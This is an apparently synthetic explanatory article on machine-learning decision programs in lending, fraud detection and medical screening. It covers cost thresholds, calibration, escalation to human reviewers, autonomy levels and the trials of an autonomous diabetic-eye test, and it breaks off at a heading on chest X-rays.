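# Machine-learning programs that make decisions in medicine, retail and finance, and how much autonomy they have

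## What a learned decision program is, and what its autonomy consists of

A learned decision program is software that gets its decision rule from data. In older software, a person writes the whole rule, such as refusing a loan if the applicant has missed three payments in the past year. The developers of a learned program choose the inputs and the general form of the rule, and a fitting procedure sets the rest using past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals use such programs to read scans and suggest doses, shops use them to order stock and set prices, and banks use them to grant credit and stop suspicious payments.

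Doctors, stock planners and loan officers used to make these decisions themselves. Many still do, with a program's output to consult. Others see only the cases the program refers to them, and some cases are never seen by a person. A program's autonomy is the extent to which its output takes effect without a person approving it first.

### Fitting a program to past cases

A lender might have records of 10,000 finished loans. Each record shows what the lender knew when the borrower applied (income, debts, missed payments, years in the job) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. Fitting means searching for a formula that estimates the probability of default from what the lender knew at the time of application.

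Gradient boosting is the most common method in UK finance. It accounted for 32% of the uses that firms reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Transformers, the family of models behind chatbots, accounted for 10%. Gradient boosting starts with a crude guess and adds small corrections. If 10% of past borrowers defaulted, it starts by giving every applicant a 10% chance of default. It then looks for a simple split of the records that removes as much of the remaining error as possible, and adjusts the estimate on each side.

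It adds the corrections on a log-odds scale, F = ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps every probability p between 0 and 1. On that scale, 10% is −2.20. Suppose the first split separates out borrowers with two or more missed payments, and the correction is +0.9 for them and −0.4 for everybody else. Converting back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)) gives probabilities of about 21% and 7%. The next split, perhaps on debts relative to income, corrects part of the remaining error, and the developers stop after several hundred rounds.

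If p is the forecast probability of default, a borrower who defaulted adds −ln(p) to the total error, and one who repaid adds −ln(1 − p). A forecast of 7% therefore adds 0.07 if the borrower repaid and 2.66 if the borrower defaulted, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total. With enough rounds, the formula would also fit the quirks of the 10,000 individual borrowers. To guard against this, developers keep some records out of the fitting and test the finished program on them.

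Nobody wrote down a reason for any of the splits, and a sum of several hundred of them is hard to read. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms that use AI applied a separate method to explain what their models do, such as ranking the inputs by influence. Even so, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood it, largely because of models from outside suppliers.

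### Prediction, choice and execution

A woman applies to this lender for an £8,000 loan. The program reads her application, fetches her credit file and predicts a 7% chance that she will default. This prediction alone does not determine whether she gets the loan.

The lender needs a rule for turning the figure into an action, which could be to approve, refuse, offer a smaller sum or ask for more documents. Suppose it approves below 10%, refuses above 25% and passes everybody in between to a loan officer. The rule depends on things the prediction leaves out, such as what a default costs, what a good loan earns and what the law allows, so a lender with thinner margins could refuse at the same 7%.

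Then comes execution. The software issues the contract and the money leaves the bank, or a refusal goes out by email.

In many systems, only the prediction is learned from data. The choice follows a few lines of rules that a manager approved, and ordinary banking software carries it out. Some programs also learn the choice, from records of how past actions turned out. An AI agent (a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through other software) can predict, choose and execute together, which makes it hard to tell where the prediction ends. Separating the three is still useful because they fail in different ways. The 7% may be a bad estimate, the cut-off may be badly placed even if the estimate is good, or the software may pay out twice even if both are fine.

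### Counting the errors

A lender tests a program of this kind by running it on finished loans that were not used to fit it and comparing its predictions with what happened. In an invented example, the lender has 1,000 such loans and flags every borrower who scores above a single cut-off as a likely defaulter.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flagged the loan | 80 (true positives) | 135 (false positives) | 215 |
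| Program cleared the loan | 20 (false negatives) | 765 (true negatives) | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that the program flags, here 80 of 100 defaulters, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 765 of 900 repayers, or 85%. A false positive is a person who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses, and a false negative is a person who gets a loan and defaults. The same four categories apply to patients in medicine, where a false negative is a missed disease.

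Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when one outcome is rare. The program's accuracy here is 84.5%, while approving everybody would score 90%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 80 of 215 here, or about 37%. It can also be misleading, because it depends on how common default is in the population. If only 20 in 1,000 people defaulted, the same program, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 defaulters and 147 people who would have repaid, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

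The table also depends on the lender having granted all 1,000 loans. Once the program starts refusing people, the lender no longer learns which of them would have paid, so it can't count the false positives.

### Between output and effect

Error rates measure how often a program is wrong. The effect of a wrong decision on a person also depends on whether anyone can check or stop it before it is carried out. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank graded this kind of human control in ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, revised the levels into the form that most later writers cite. The right-hand column applies them to the £8,000 loan.

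| Level | What the computer does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An officer reads the file unaided |
| 2–3 | Lists all the options, or narrows them to a few | The screen shows possible offers |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "approve £8,000" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The officer clicks and the money goes out |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The money goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
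| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The officer receives notice of every loan made |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person on request (8) or at its own discretion (9) | The officer looks loans up, or sees only those the program reports |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | No officer takes part |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person agrees, so a loan is delayed if the officer isn't paying attention. At level 6, that inattention lets the loan go through. From level 7 upward, a person can review a decision only after it has taken effect, if at all.

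Parasuraman and his co-authors also split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. They give each function its own level of automation instead of grading the system as a whole. The lender's program might fetch and score credit files with no human involvement, only recommend a decision, and leave the payment to a clerk. Prediction is part of analysis, and the last two functions are the same as choice and execution.

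A profile is harder to compare than one number. For that reason, *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers draw the line on AI autonomy, uses a single five-level scale to give each task one level of human–AI control, even when the tasks are very different. It calls the step from advising to doing the "action boundary". *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) summarises the position of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects that on any one-dimensional scale, more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes, so that a system can have plenty of both. An example would be a lender's program that pays out loans by itself, but which any officer can stop, inspect and reverse within the hour.

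### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade autonomy by the user's role instead of the machine's. They keep the model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) fixed and change only what the user can do.

- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request, and where it proposes an action it waits for approval.
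- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, can edit its work and can take over at any moment.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or has reached a consequential action that requires a signature.
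- As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The control a person loses at each step is quite specific, so these roles are easier to check against a real system than a phrase like "human oversight". The ten levels grade what the computer does, so the roles show a hospital manager more directly whether a nurse can take over or only object. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the roles to sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at the higher levels.

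Feng and colleagues' scheme needs care outside office software. It defines the user as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI, so a lender could have one program approve another program's loans and still be at the approver level with no person involved. The loan applicant or patient affected by the decision may also hold none of the five roles.

The same essay separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy. One that has access to many tools but stops to ask for feedback has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

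### Capability and permission

Writers define autonomy in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, while Feng and colleagues treat it as the extent to which developers have designed the agent to operate without the user. If the lender puts an officer between the program and the applicant, the program keeps its autonomy under the first definition but loses most of it under the second. The second definition is the useful one for somebody who wants to know what a system will do to a loan applicant, and a separate term is needed for capability.

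*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), builds a company procedure on this distinction. The procedure rates what a system can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. The capability rating only sets a ceiling on the permission. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether the actions are reversible and who is accountable, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person has full control, the system goes back for redesign. The idea comes from offices, where employees may need approval for work they are able to do.

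Two of the company's systems have less autonomy than their capabilities allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and execute the whole repair (C4), but a person supervises it and approves the consequential steps (A3), because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems rely on. Zheng and colleagues say that it could also run at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without a new assessment of its capability. The other system helps engineers who go through about 20,000 field reports a year. It can act (C3) but only gives advice (A2). There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

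The paper shows that a company can assign permission separately, but it gives no error or accident rates for either system, so it doesn't show whether doing so prevents harm. Its A3 level is also rather broad. An action qualifies if a person approves it, if it is reversible, or if it has some other safeguard. These protections are very different, yet a loan payment would qualify either if a loan officer signed it or if the lender could recover the money afterwards.

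A program's permission to act can also change while its model stays the same. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, requires the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. The experienced users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, and they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

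Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the agents could handle. That may well be right, but Anthropic sells the agents, and its own model rated the actions. Close to half of the actions were also software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about clinics or shops.

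In the Bank of England survey, financial firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses. They classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous decisions, and only 2% of all uses as fully autonomous. Each use counts once, so a fraud filter that handles millions of payments counts the same as a tool that sorts one team's email. The figures are also nearly two years old. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still takes its adoption rate from the survey. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects results from a new edition, which also covers agents, by the end of 2026.

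### Four questions for placing a system

A single autonomy level, such as A3, omits too much, and a full profile is cumbersome. Four questions identify the differences that matter to the person affected by the decision.

1. Does the output take effect without approval? This separates advice from decision. Approval has to come from a person, and a veto that lapses after an hour is not approval.
2. Which cases must be escalated? Escalation means passing a case to a person because the program may not, or should not, decide it. A program that decides alone may do so only for small loans or repeat prescriptions.
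3. Who reviews afterwards, and how many cases? Somebody who checks every decision the next morning and somebody who samples one in a thousand are both "reviewing".
4. Can the effect be undone? Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to program code, which a developer can roll back, with a command to a chemical plant. A reversible effect also needs somebody to notice the mistake while reversing it still helps.

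The answers to these four questions can differ between two lenders that bought the same model and receive the same 7% forecast. At the first, an officer sees the figure, decides every application herself, and signs before any money is paid. The model cannot pay anyone, so the other three questions hardly arise, although her decision may lean heavily on the figure. How far reviewers correct such programs has to be measured, and Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping among their open problems. At the second lender, loans below £10,000 with a forecast under 10% are paid automatically within a minute. Forecasts between 10% and 25% go to an officer, as do larger sums, and an auditor reads fifty of the automatic approvals each month. The lender can demand its £8,000 back, but the borrower may have spent it. If the true risk was 30%, the officer at the first lender could still find out before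 the loan is paid, while the second lender will probably learn of it from a missed instalment.

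## From prediction to automatic decision

The lender in the earlier example approves loans below a 10% risk of default, refuses them above 25% and refers everybody in between to an officer. A lender can pick such figures by habit or calculate them from what each kind of mistake costs.

### The cost threshold

Suppose that a default on a small loan costs the lender L = £1,000, and that refusing somebody who would have repaid costs it G = £250 in lost profit. If p is the probability of default, approving has an expected cost of pL and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)G. The lender should approve when

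pL < (1 − p)G, which rearranges to p < G / (L + G).

The threshold, the predicted probability at which the program switches actions, is therefore 250 / 1,250 = 0.20. For an applicant at 7%, approval costs £70 on average and refusal costs £232.50. For an applicant at 30%, approval costs £300 and refusal £175, so the lender refuses her even though she would probably repay.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any table of costs and warns about a common accounting mistake. The costs published with a well-known set of German credit data are 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for either correct decision. But the bank neither gains nor loses money by refusing an applicant, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry, and the 1 should be recorded as a profit on loans to good customers. The mistake doesn't change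 the threshold here, which is 1/6 either way because it depends only on the difference between approving and refusing each kind of applicant, but it does make the bank's total profit or loss wrong.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% when it approves a genuine one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, while refusing a genuine one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A shop deciding how much stock to order similarly balances the cost of ordering too much against the cost of ordering too little.

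### When a reviewer is worth the money

If a loan officer who is always right can review cases for £40 each, review costs less than automatic approval when 40 < 1,000p, or p > 0.04. It costs less than automatic refusal when 40 < 250(1 − p), or p < 0.84. The officer should review every case in the escalation band, where p is between 0.04 and 0.84.

An officer who errs in 10% of cases costs more than £40, because the lender also pays for the mistakes:

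40 + 0.1 × [1,000p + 250(1 − p)] = 65 + 75p.

This is below 1,000p when p > 65/925, or about 0.07, and below 250(1 − p) when p < 185/325, or about 0.57. For any review cost c and error rate e, both conditions hold when p is between (c + eG) / ((1 − e)L + eG) and ((1 − e)G − c) / (eL + (1 − e)G).

To see what this means for staffing, take an invented lender with 1,000 applications a day.

| Predicted risk | Applications | With a perfect officer | With an officer who errs in 10% |
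|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | 500 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.04–0.07 | 200 | Review | Approve |
| 0.07–0.57 | 240 | Review | Review |
| 0.57–0.84 | 50 | Review | Refuse |
| Above 0.84 | 10 | Refuse | Refuse |

The lender should send 490 cases a day to officers who never make mistakes, but only 240 to officers who sometimes do. If each officer reviews 30 cases a day, that requires just over 16 officers or eight, respectively. More accurate officers therefore justify a larger review team, which may surprise a manager who responds to reviewers' mistakes by ordering more review. At p = 0.20, either automatic decision costs £200 on average, while review by an officer with error rate e costs 40 + 400e. Once officers are wrong 40% of the time, no case is worth sending to them.

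A lender with only four officers can't review all 240 cases. Review by the fallible officer saves £27.50 at p = 0.10, £120 at 0.20 and £55 at 0.40, so the lender should send the four officers the cases where review saves most, which lie in a narrower band around the threshold. If the officers took cases in order of arrival, they would spend some of their time on cases where review saves less.

The calculation assumes the same error rate for every case, but reviewers find some cases much harder than others. It also assumes that a review costs only £40. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) points out that review takes time, which can matter a great deal in a medical emergency. In an emergency, c should also include the harm caused by the delay, which may be far larger than the reviewer's wages.

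### Calibration

All these cut-offs rely on calibration, which is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 1,000 applicants with a 7% predicted risk of default go on to default.

A program can rank applicants correctly by risk and still be badly calibrated. Elkan describes this in naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple programs that treat their inputs as independent pieces of evidence. Their ranking tends to be right, but their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the lender's program has this fault and doubles every applicant's true log-odds. With the band at 0.07 to 0.57, it sorts people as follows.

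| True risk | Predicted risk | What the program does | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | Approves | Approve |
| 15% | 3% | Approves | Send to review |
| 30% | 16% | Sends to review | Send to review |
| 55% | 60% | Refuses | Send to review |

The officers now review only applicants whose true risk is between about 22% and 53%. Each applicant with a 15% risk costs the lender £150 on average, instead of the £76 it would cost to review her, and no officer reviews the applicant with a 55% risk. The review team would not notice the missing cases, because they never see them.

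To find this fault, developers group past cases by forecast and count the outcomes. If 500 borrowers had forecasts near 3%, about 15 should have defaulted. If 75 did, the true rate was 15%. Developers can then fit a correction that maps each raw score to the observed default rate without changing the order in which applicants are ranked. But the lender can do this only for loans it granted.

A program can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it gives every borrower a 10% chance of default when 10% of all borrowers default. A program can also be right on average while its forecasts are too low for one group of applicants and too high for another, which puts the band in the wrong place for both.

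Calibration can also fail when the applicants change, one form of drift. Elkan gives a correction for the case where the overall rate of default shifts but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. If the program learned from a population with 10% defaults and now serves one with 20%, it should multiply each applicant's odds of default by 2.25. A forecast of 7% becomes 14.5%. Without the correction, the lender automatically approves applicants with forecasts between 3.3% and 7%, who should now go to an officer.

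### Learning when to escalate

The band depends only on p. C. K. Chow's 1957 reject rule similarly relies on the program's confidence. Passing a case on carries a fixed penalty, and the program decides the case itself only when the expected penalty for an error is lower. But an officer may be excellent at assessing self-employed applicants and poor at assessing students, and if the band doesn't account for this, she will receive both.

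Research on "learning to defer" derives the escalation rule from records of which cases the reviewer got right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to pass a case to the reviewer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the program to be right. When the program has an 85% chance of being right, for example, the reviewer should decide if they are right about 95% of such cases, but not if they are right about only 70%.

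The program learns this rule by treating "defer" as one more possible answer and dividing a total weight of 1 among all the answers. During fitting, each case adds −ln(weight on the true answer) to the error, and if the expert got that case right, it also adds −ln(weight on deferral). Deferral therefore gains weight only from cases that the expert got right. With enough data, the program in the example puts 0.85/1.95 = 0.44 on its best ordinary answer and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49 on deferral, so it defers.

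Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using real people's answers to simulate an expert. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time. In that system, the program decided about half of the images and got 99.2% of those right. An older method, which fits the program and a model of the expert separately and compares their confidence, reached 95.1% accuracy.

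Fitting both parts together allows the program to neglect the cases that the expert handles well and concentrate on the rest. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that the program will then perform worst on the neglected cases, but will still have to decide them if the reviewers are away. This objection seems strong for a bank with a night shift.

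Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, use separate models to estimate the probability of fraud and how likely each analyst is to be right about a given alert. A solver then distributes the whole batch of alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The analyst model needs only one analyst's verdict per past case, which is usually all a bank has. The method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average across a range of fraud scenarios, but the nine analysts were synthetic.

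Another obstacle is that hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic programs they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system developed largely at Google that works as a wrapper around such a program. For each past case, CoDoC needs the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the program or the clinicians did better at each score, and so learns an escalation band from data. It typically accepts the program's verdict at very low and very high scores and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

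Researchers tested a machine-learning program on the mammograms of 25,856 women screened in England, where two people normally read each case and an arbitrator may settle disagreements. A program that deferred to that process only when needed would have cut readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, and recalls for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, while finding as many cancers.

CoDoC did less well with chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka. It improved on three of five commercial programs but not on the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. Even when the researchers fitted CoDoC directly to the test cases, with up to ten separate bands, the gain for those two was almost zero. Escalation helps only if people are right about some cases that the program gets wrong, and if the program's scores help identify those cases. A hospital can check both conditions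 on its own records before it hires anyone to review escalated cases.

All of these results come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical". The clinicians in it gave their opinions without knowing that a program had found the case difficult. The work saved also varies a lot. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports 74–92% fewer radiologist assessments in grading liver scarring. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, a program that looked for additional illnesses in medical records had to refer about half of the patients to clinicians to raise its F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and precision) from 0.70 to 0.82.

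Newer methods drop the assumption that a reviewer is equally good all day. The escalation rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right, so the program keeps more cases as the expert tires. On chest X-rays, this raised the system's average AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the test used a simulated radiologist whose fatigue was exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart. The paper also notes that the program can't detect a reviewer's recovery if it has stopped sending her cases, and that human oversight shrinks whenever the program wrongly classifies her as tired.

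Better overall accuracy can hide worse treatment of some people. Mozannar and Sontag compared how often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the program alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets. When the older confidence method combined the program and the expert, the gap rose to 0.45, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. A system can therefore be unfair even if its human reviewer is fair, because the escalation rule determines whose cases the reviewer sees.

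### Programs that learn by acting

The programs described so far learn from past records and classify one case at a time. A decision about one applicant doesn't change the next applicant.

A bandit program learns from the results of its own actions, but it gets no data on the actions it didn't take. A shop that shows a customer a 10% discount never learns what she would have done at full price. The program therefore has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that looks second-best in order to learn more about it. A lender can explore by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whose predicted risk is above its limit, and it pays for the information through the expected loss on those loans.

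In reinforcement learning, each action also changes the situation in which the program acts next. For example, today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. The program therefore has to maximise the total reward over a sequence of actions, and a choice that looks poor today may be the best one over a month. Escalation can have this structure too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats it as a sequential problem because each referral adds to the reviewer's workload and so affects how well she judges later cases.

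The cost calculation is harder to apply to AI agents. An agent that handles a refund might read the complaint, look up the order, write to the customer and issue the payment, so there is no single p to compare with a threshold. Errors also accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the agent gets the whole task right only 82% of the time. Companies can instead require a person to approve particular actions, such as any refund above £200.

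### Hard limits

A hard limit is a fixed rule outside the learned model that bars certain actions, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted drugs. The cost threshold can't replace it because the threshold relies on p, which may be wrong. If a software update made the lender's system read incomes in pence as pounds, every applicant would look a hundred times richer, the forecasts would drop to 1%, and the threshold would approve nearly everybody. A cap of £10,000 per loan would still hold, because it doesn't use the forecast. A further cap of £500,000 a day on automatic lending would stop payments after fifty loans of the maximum size.

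Developers could write the limit into the program's objective as a penalty, but the program would then break the limit whenever the expected gain was larger than the penalty. A separate rule is also easier to test and change. Alves and colleagues make this argument about reviewers' workloads. Earlier methods added a penalty during fitting to discourage overuse of an expert, but this does not help when that expert is absent for a day. Alves and colleagues therefore impose the workload limits at the time of decision and leave the models unchanged.

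Hard limits are blunt. They block some good actions, and they do nothing about a bad loan of £9,000.

### Whose costs count

The organisation that deploys the program chooses L and G or accepts a supplier's preset values. Even a lender that never writes them down sets their ratio by using a threshold. A threshold of 0.20 implies that a default is four times as bad as a wrong refusal, and a threshold of 0.10 implies that it is nine times as bad.

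Much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on people other than the decision-maker. In Elkan's card example, a wrongly refused customer counts only as $20 of annoyance, the bank's estimate of its own loss. Suppose a wrongly refused borrower loses £250 by going to a more expensive lender. If the lender counted her loss along with its own, the threshold would rise to 500 / 1,500 = 0.33, and it would approve people it now refuses. But default also hurts borrowers. If it costs them £1,000 in fees and damaged credit, the threshold falls back to 500 / 2,500 = 0.20. Counting everyone's losses therefore doesn't always favour approval. Someone also has to estimate those losses, and a lender has little commercial reason to do so.

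CoDoC makes the choice explicit with a setting that trades sensitivity against specificity. With one human reader as the fallback, one setting gave 72.6% sensitivity and 91.8% specificity on the English mammograms, and another gave 64.4% and 96.5%. In that test, the more sensitive setting flagged about 34 more cancers and raised about 1,200 more false alarms. Whether finding one more cancer is worth about 35 false alarms is a value judgment, and the women affected by both kinds of error don't choose the setting.

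The same problem affects who gets a human review. The lender pays £40 for each review, so it buys one only when the review saves it more than that. If a wrong refusal costs the lender £40 or less, because other customers are easy to find, a lender following this calculation never sends a refusal to an officer, however much the applicant loses by it.

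## Diagnosis without a specialist

Some programs now diagnose certain cases without a specialist. The best-studied example is a test for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. The disease is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Early treatment works best, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend.

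In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy in a family doctor's office without an eye doctor reading the images. It is now sold as LumineticsCore. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

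### A diabetic-eye test, step by step

The operator can be an ordinary member of the clinic's staff. In the trial that led to the authorisation, the operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. They followed this procedure:

1. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one on the fovea (the point of sharpest vision).
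2. An image-quality program checks within seconds whether the photographs show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they fail, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all.
3. If the third attempt fails, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and has three more attempts.
4. A diagnostic program examines the photographs. Separate detectors search for the typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned program combines their findings into one verdict for the patient.
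5. The result is "more than mild retinopathy detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality".

Patients who test positive go to an eye doctor, who examines their eyes and decides on treatment. Those who test negative go home until the next yearly test, without anyone approving the result. The manufacturer sets the threshold between positive and negative results in advance.

### The 2018 trial

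Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Certified photographers also took three-dimensional photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's images, and scans that measure retinal thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs and scans without seeing the program's results, and the study judged the program's accuracy against their grades.

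Complete results were available for 819 people. The program flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. These raw counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. The model adjusts the specificity because the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes midway through the trial, to get enough cases of the disease.

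The paper presents the sensitivity of 87.2% as beating a target of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The figures also leave out 33 people whose photographs were never good enough, ten of whom had the disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to about 83%, although a clinic would know that it had no result for them. The manufacturer funded the trial, but an outside company locked the program beforehand and kept the manufacturer away from the results until the data were final.

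Specialists also miss cases. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

### The cases that nobody rereads

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and the program performs as it did in the trial.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
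| Program refers the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Program clears the patient | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 84 healthy people lose some time and may worry, but the eye doctor corrects the mistake at the appointment. The 13 people whose disease the program missed go home with a reassuring result, and nobody checks their photographs again, so the clinic can't find more cases than the program does. The clinic could pay an eye doctor to reread all 829 negative sets, but if the doctor spotted half of the missed cases, each case found would take nearly 130 readings.

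Instead, the 13 patients the program missed depend on next year's test. If all 13 came back and the program again had an 87.2% chance of finding each case, it would catch about 11. If only half came back, it would catch fewer than six. Both estimates may be too high, because the program could miss the same eye twice for the same reason, such as damage outside the area the camera covers.

The disease becomes easier to detect as it gets worse. In the trial, the program flagged everybody above a certain grade of severity, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. Swelling at the centre of the retina is harder to detect because it barely shows in a flat photograph. The program flagged 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed it.

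### Results outside the trial

The program did much worse at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 875 patients there in 2020 and 2021. The program gave a diagnosis for only 63.4% of them. Staff could not get images of 10.5%, and the program rejected the images of the other 26.1%.

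Much of the failure rate comes from the study's rules. Staff gave no eye drops and could not retake photographs the program rejected, whereas 23.6% of participants in the 2018 trial needed drops to get a result. Hunfeld and colleagues chose these rules to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present. Patients without a result were older, averaging over 60 compared with 46 for the others. Cataracts and small pupils also made failure more likely. The photographer's practice also mattered. One medical student had 46.9% of their image sets rejected on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

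When the program did give a grade, it agreed with an eye doctor's examination in 54.2% of patients. Its grade was too severe in 41.0% and too mild in 4.8%. When eye doctors graded the same photographs and disagreed with the program, it had also usually given the more severe grade, so doctors overlooking disease doesn't fully explain the difference. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the program. Their test was harder than the American one, however, because it used four grades instead of a yes or no and included children and people who had already had laser treatment. The FDA authorisation covers only adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

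Newer competing systems have better reported figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives about 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity for EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020. For AEYE-DS, which works with handheld cameras, it gives 92–93% sensitivity and 89–94% specificity, and more than 99% of patients received a result. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients, but several of these researchers work for the system's manufacturer.

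The best argument for these programs may be that they get more people tested. In ACCESS, a randomised trial summarised in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an autonomous program raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. A flawless eye doctor who sees half of the patients finds 50 of every 100 cases, while a program with 87.2% sensitivity that tests everybody finds 87. It is less certain that this saves anyone's sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most of the evidence concerns diagnostic accuracy, not what happens to patients.

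### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

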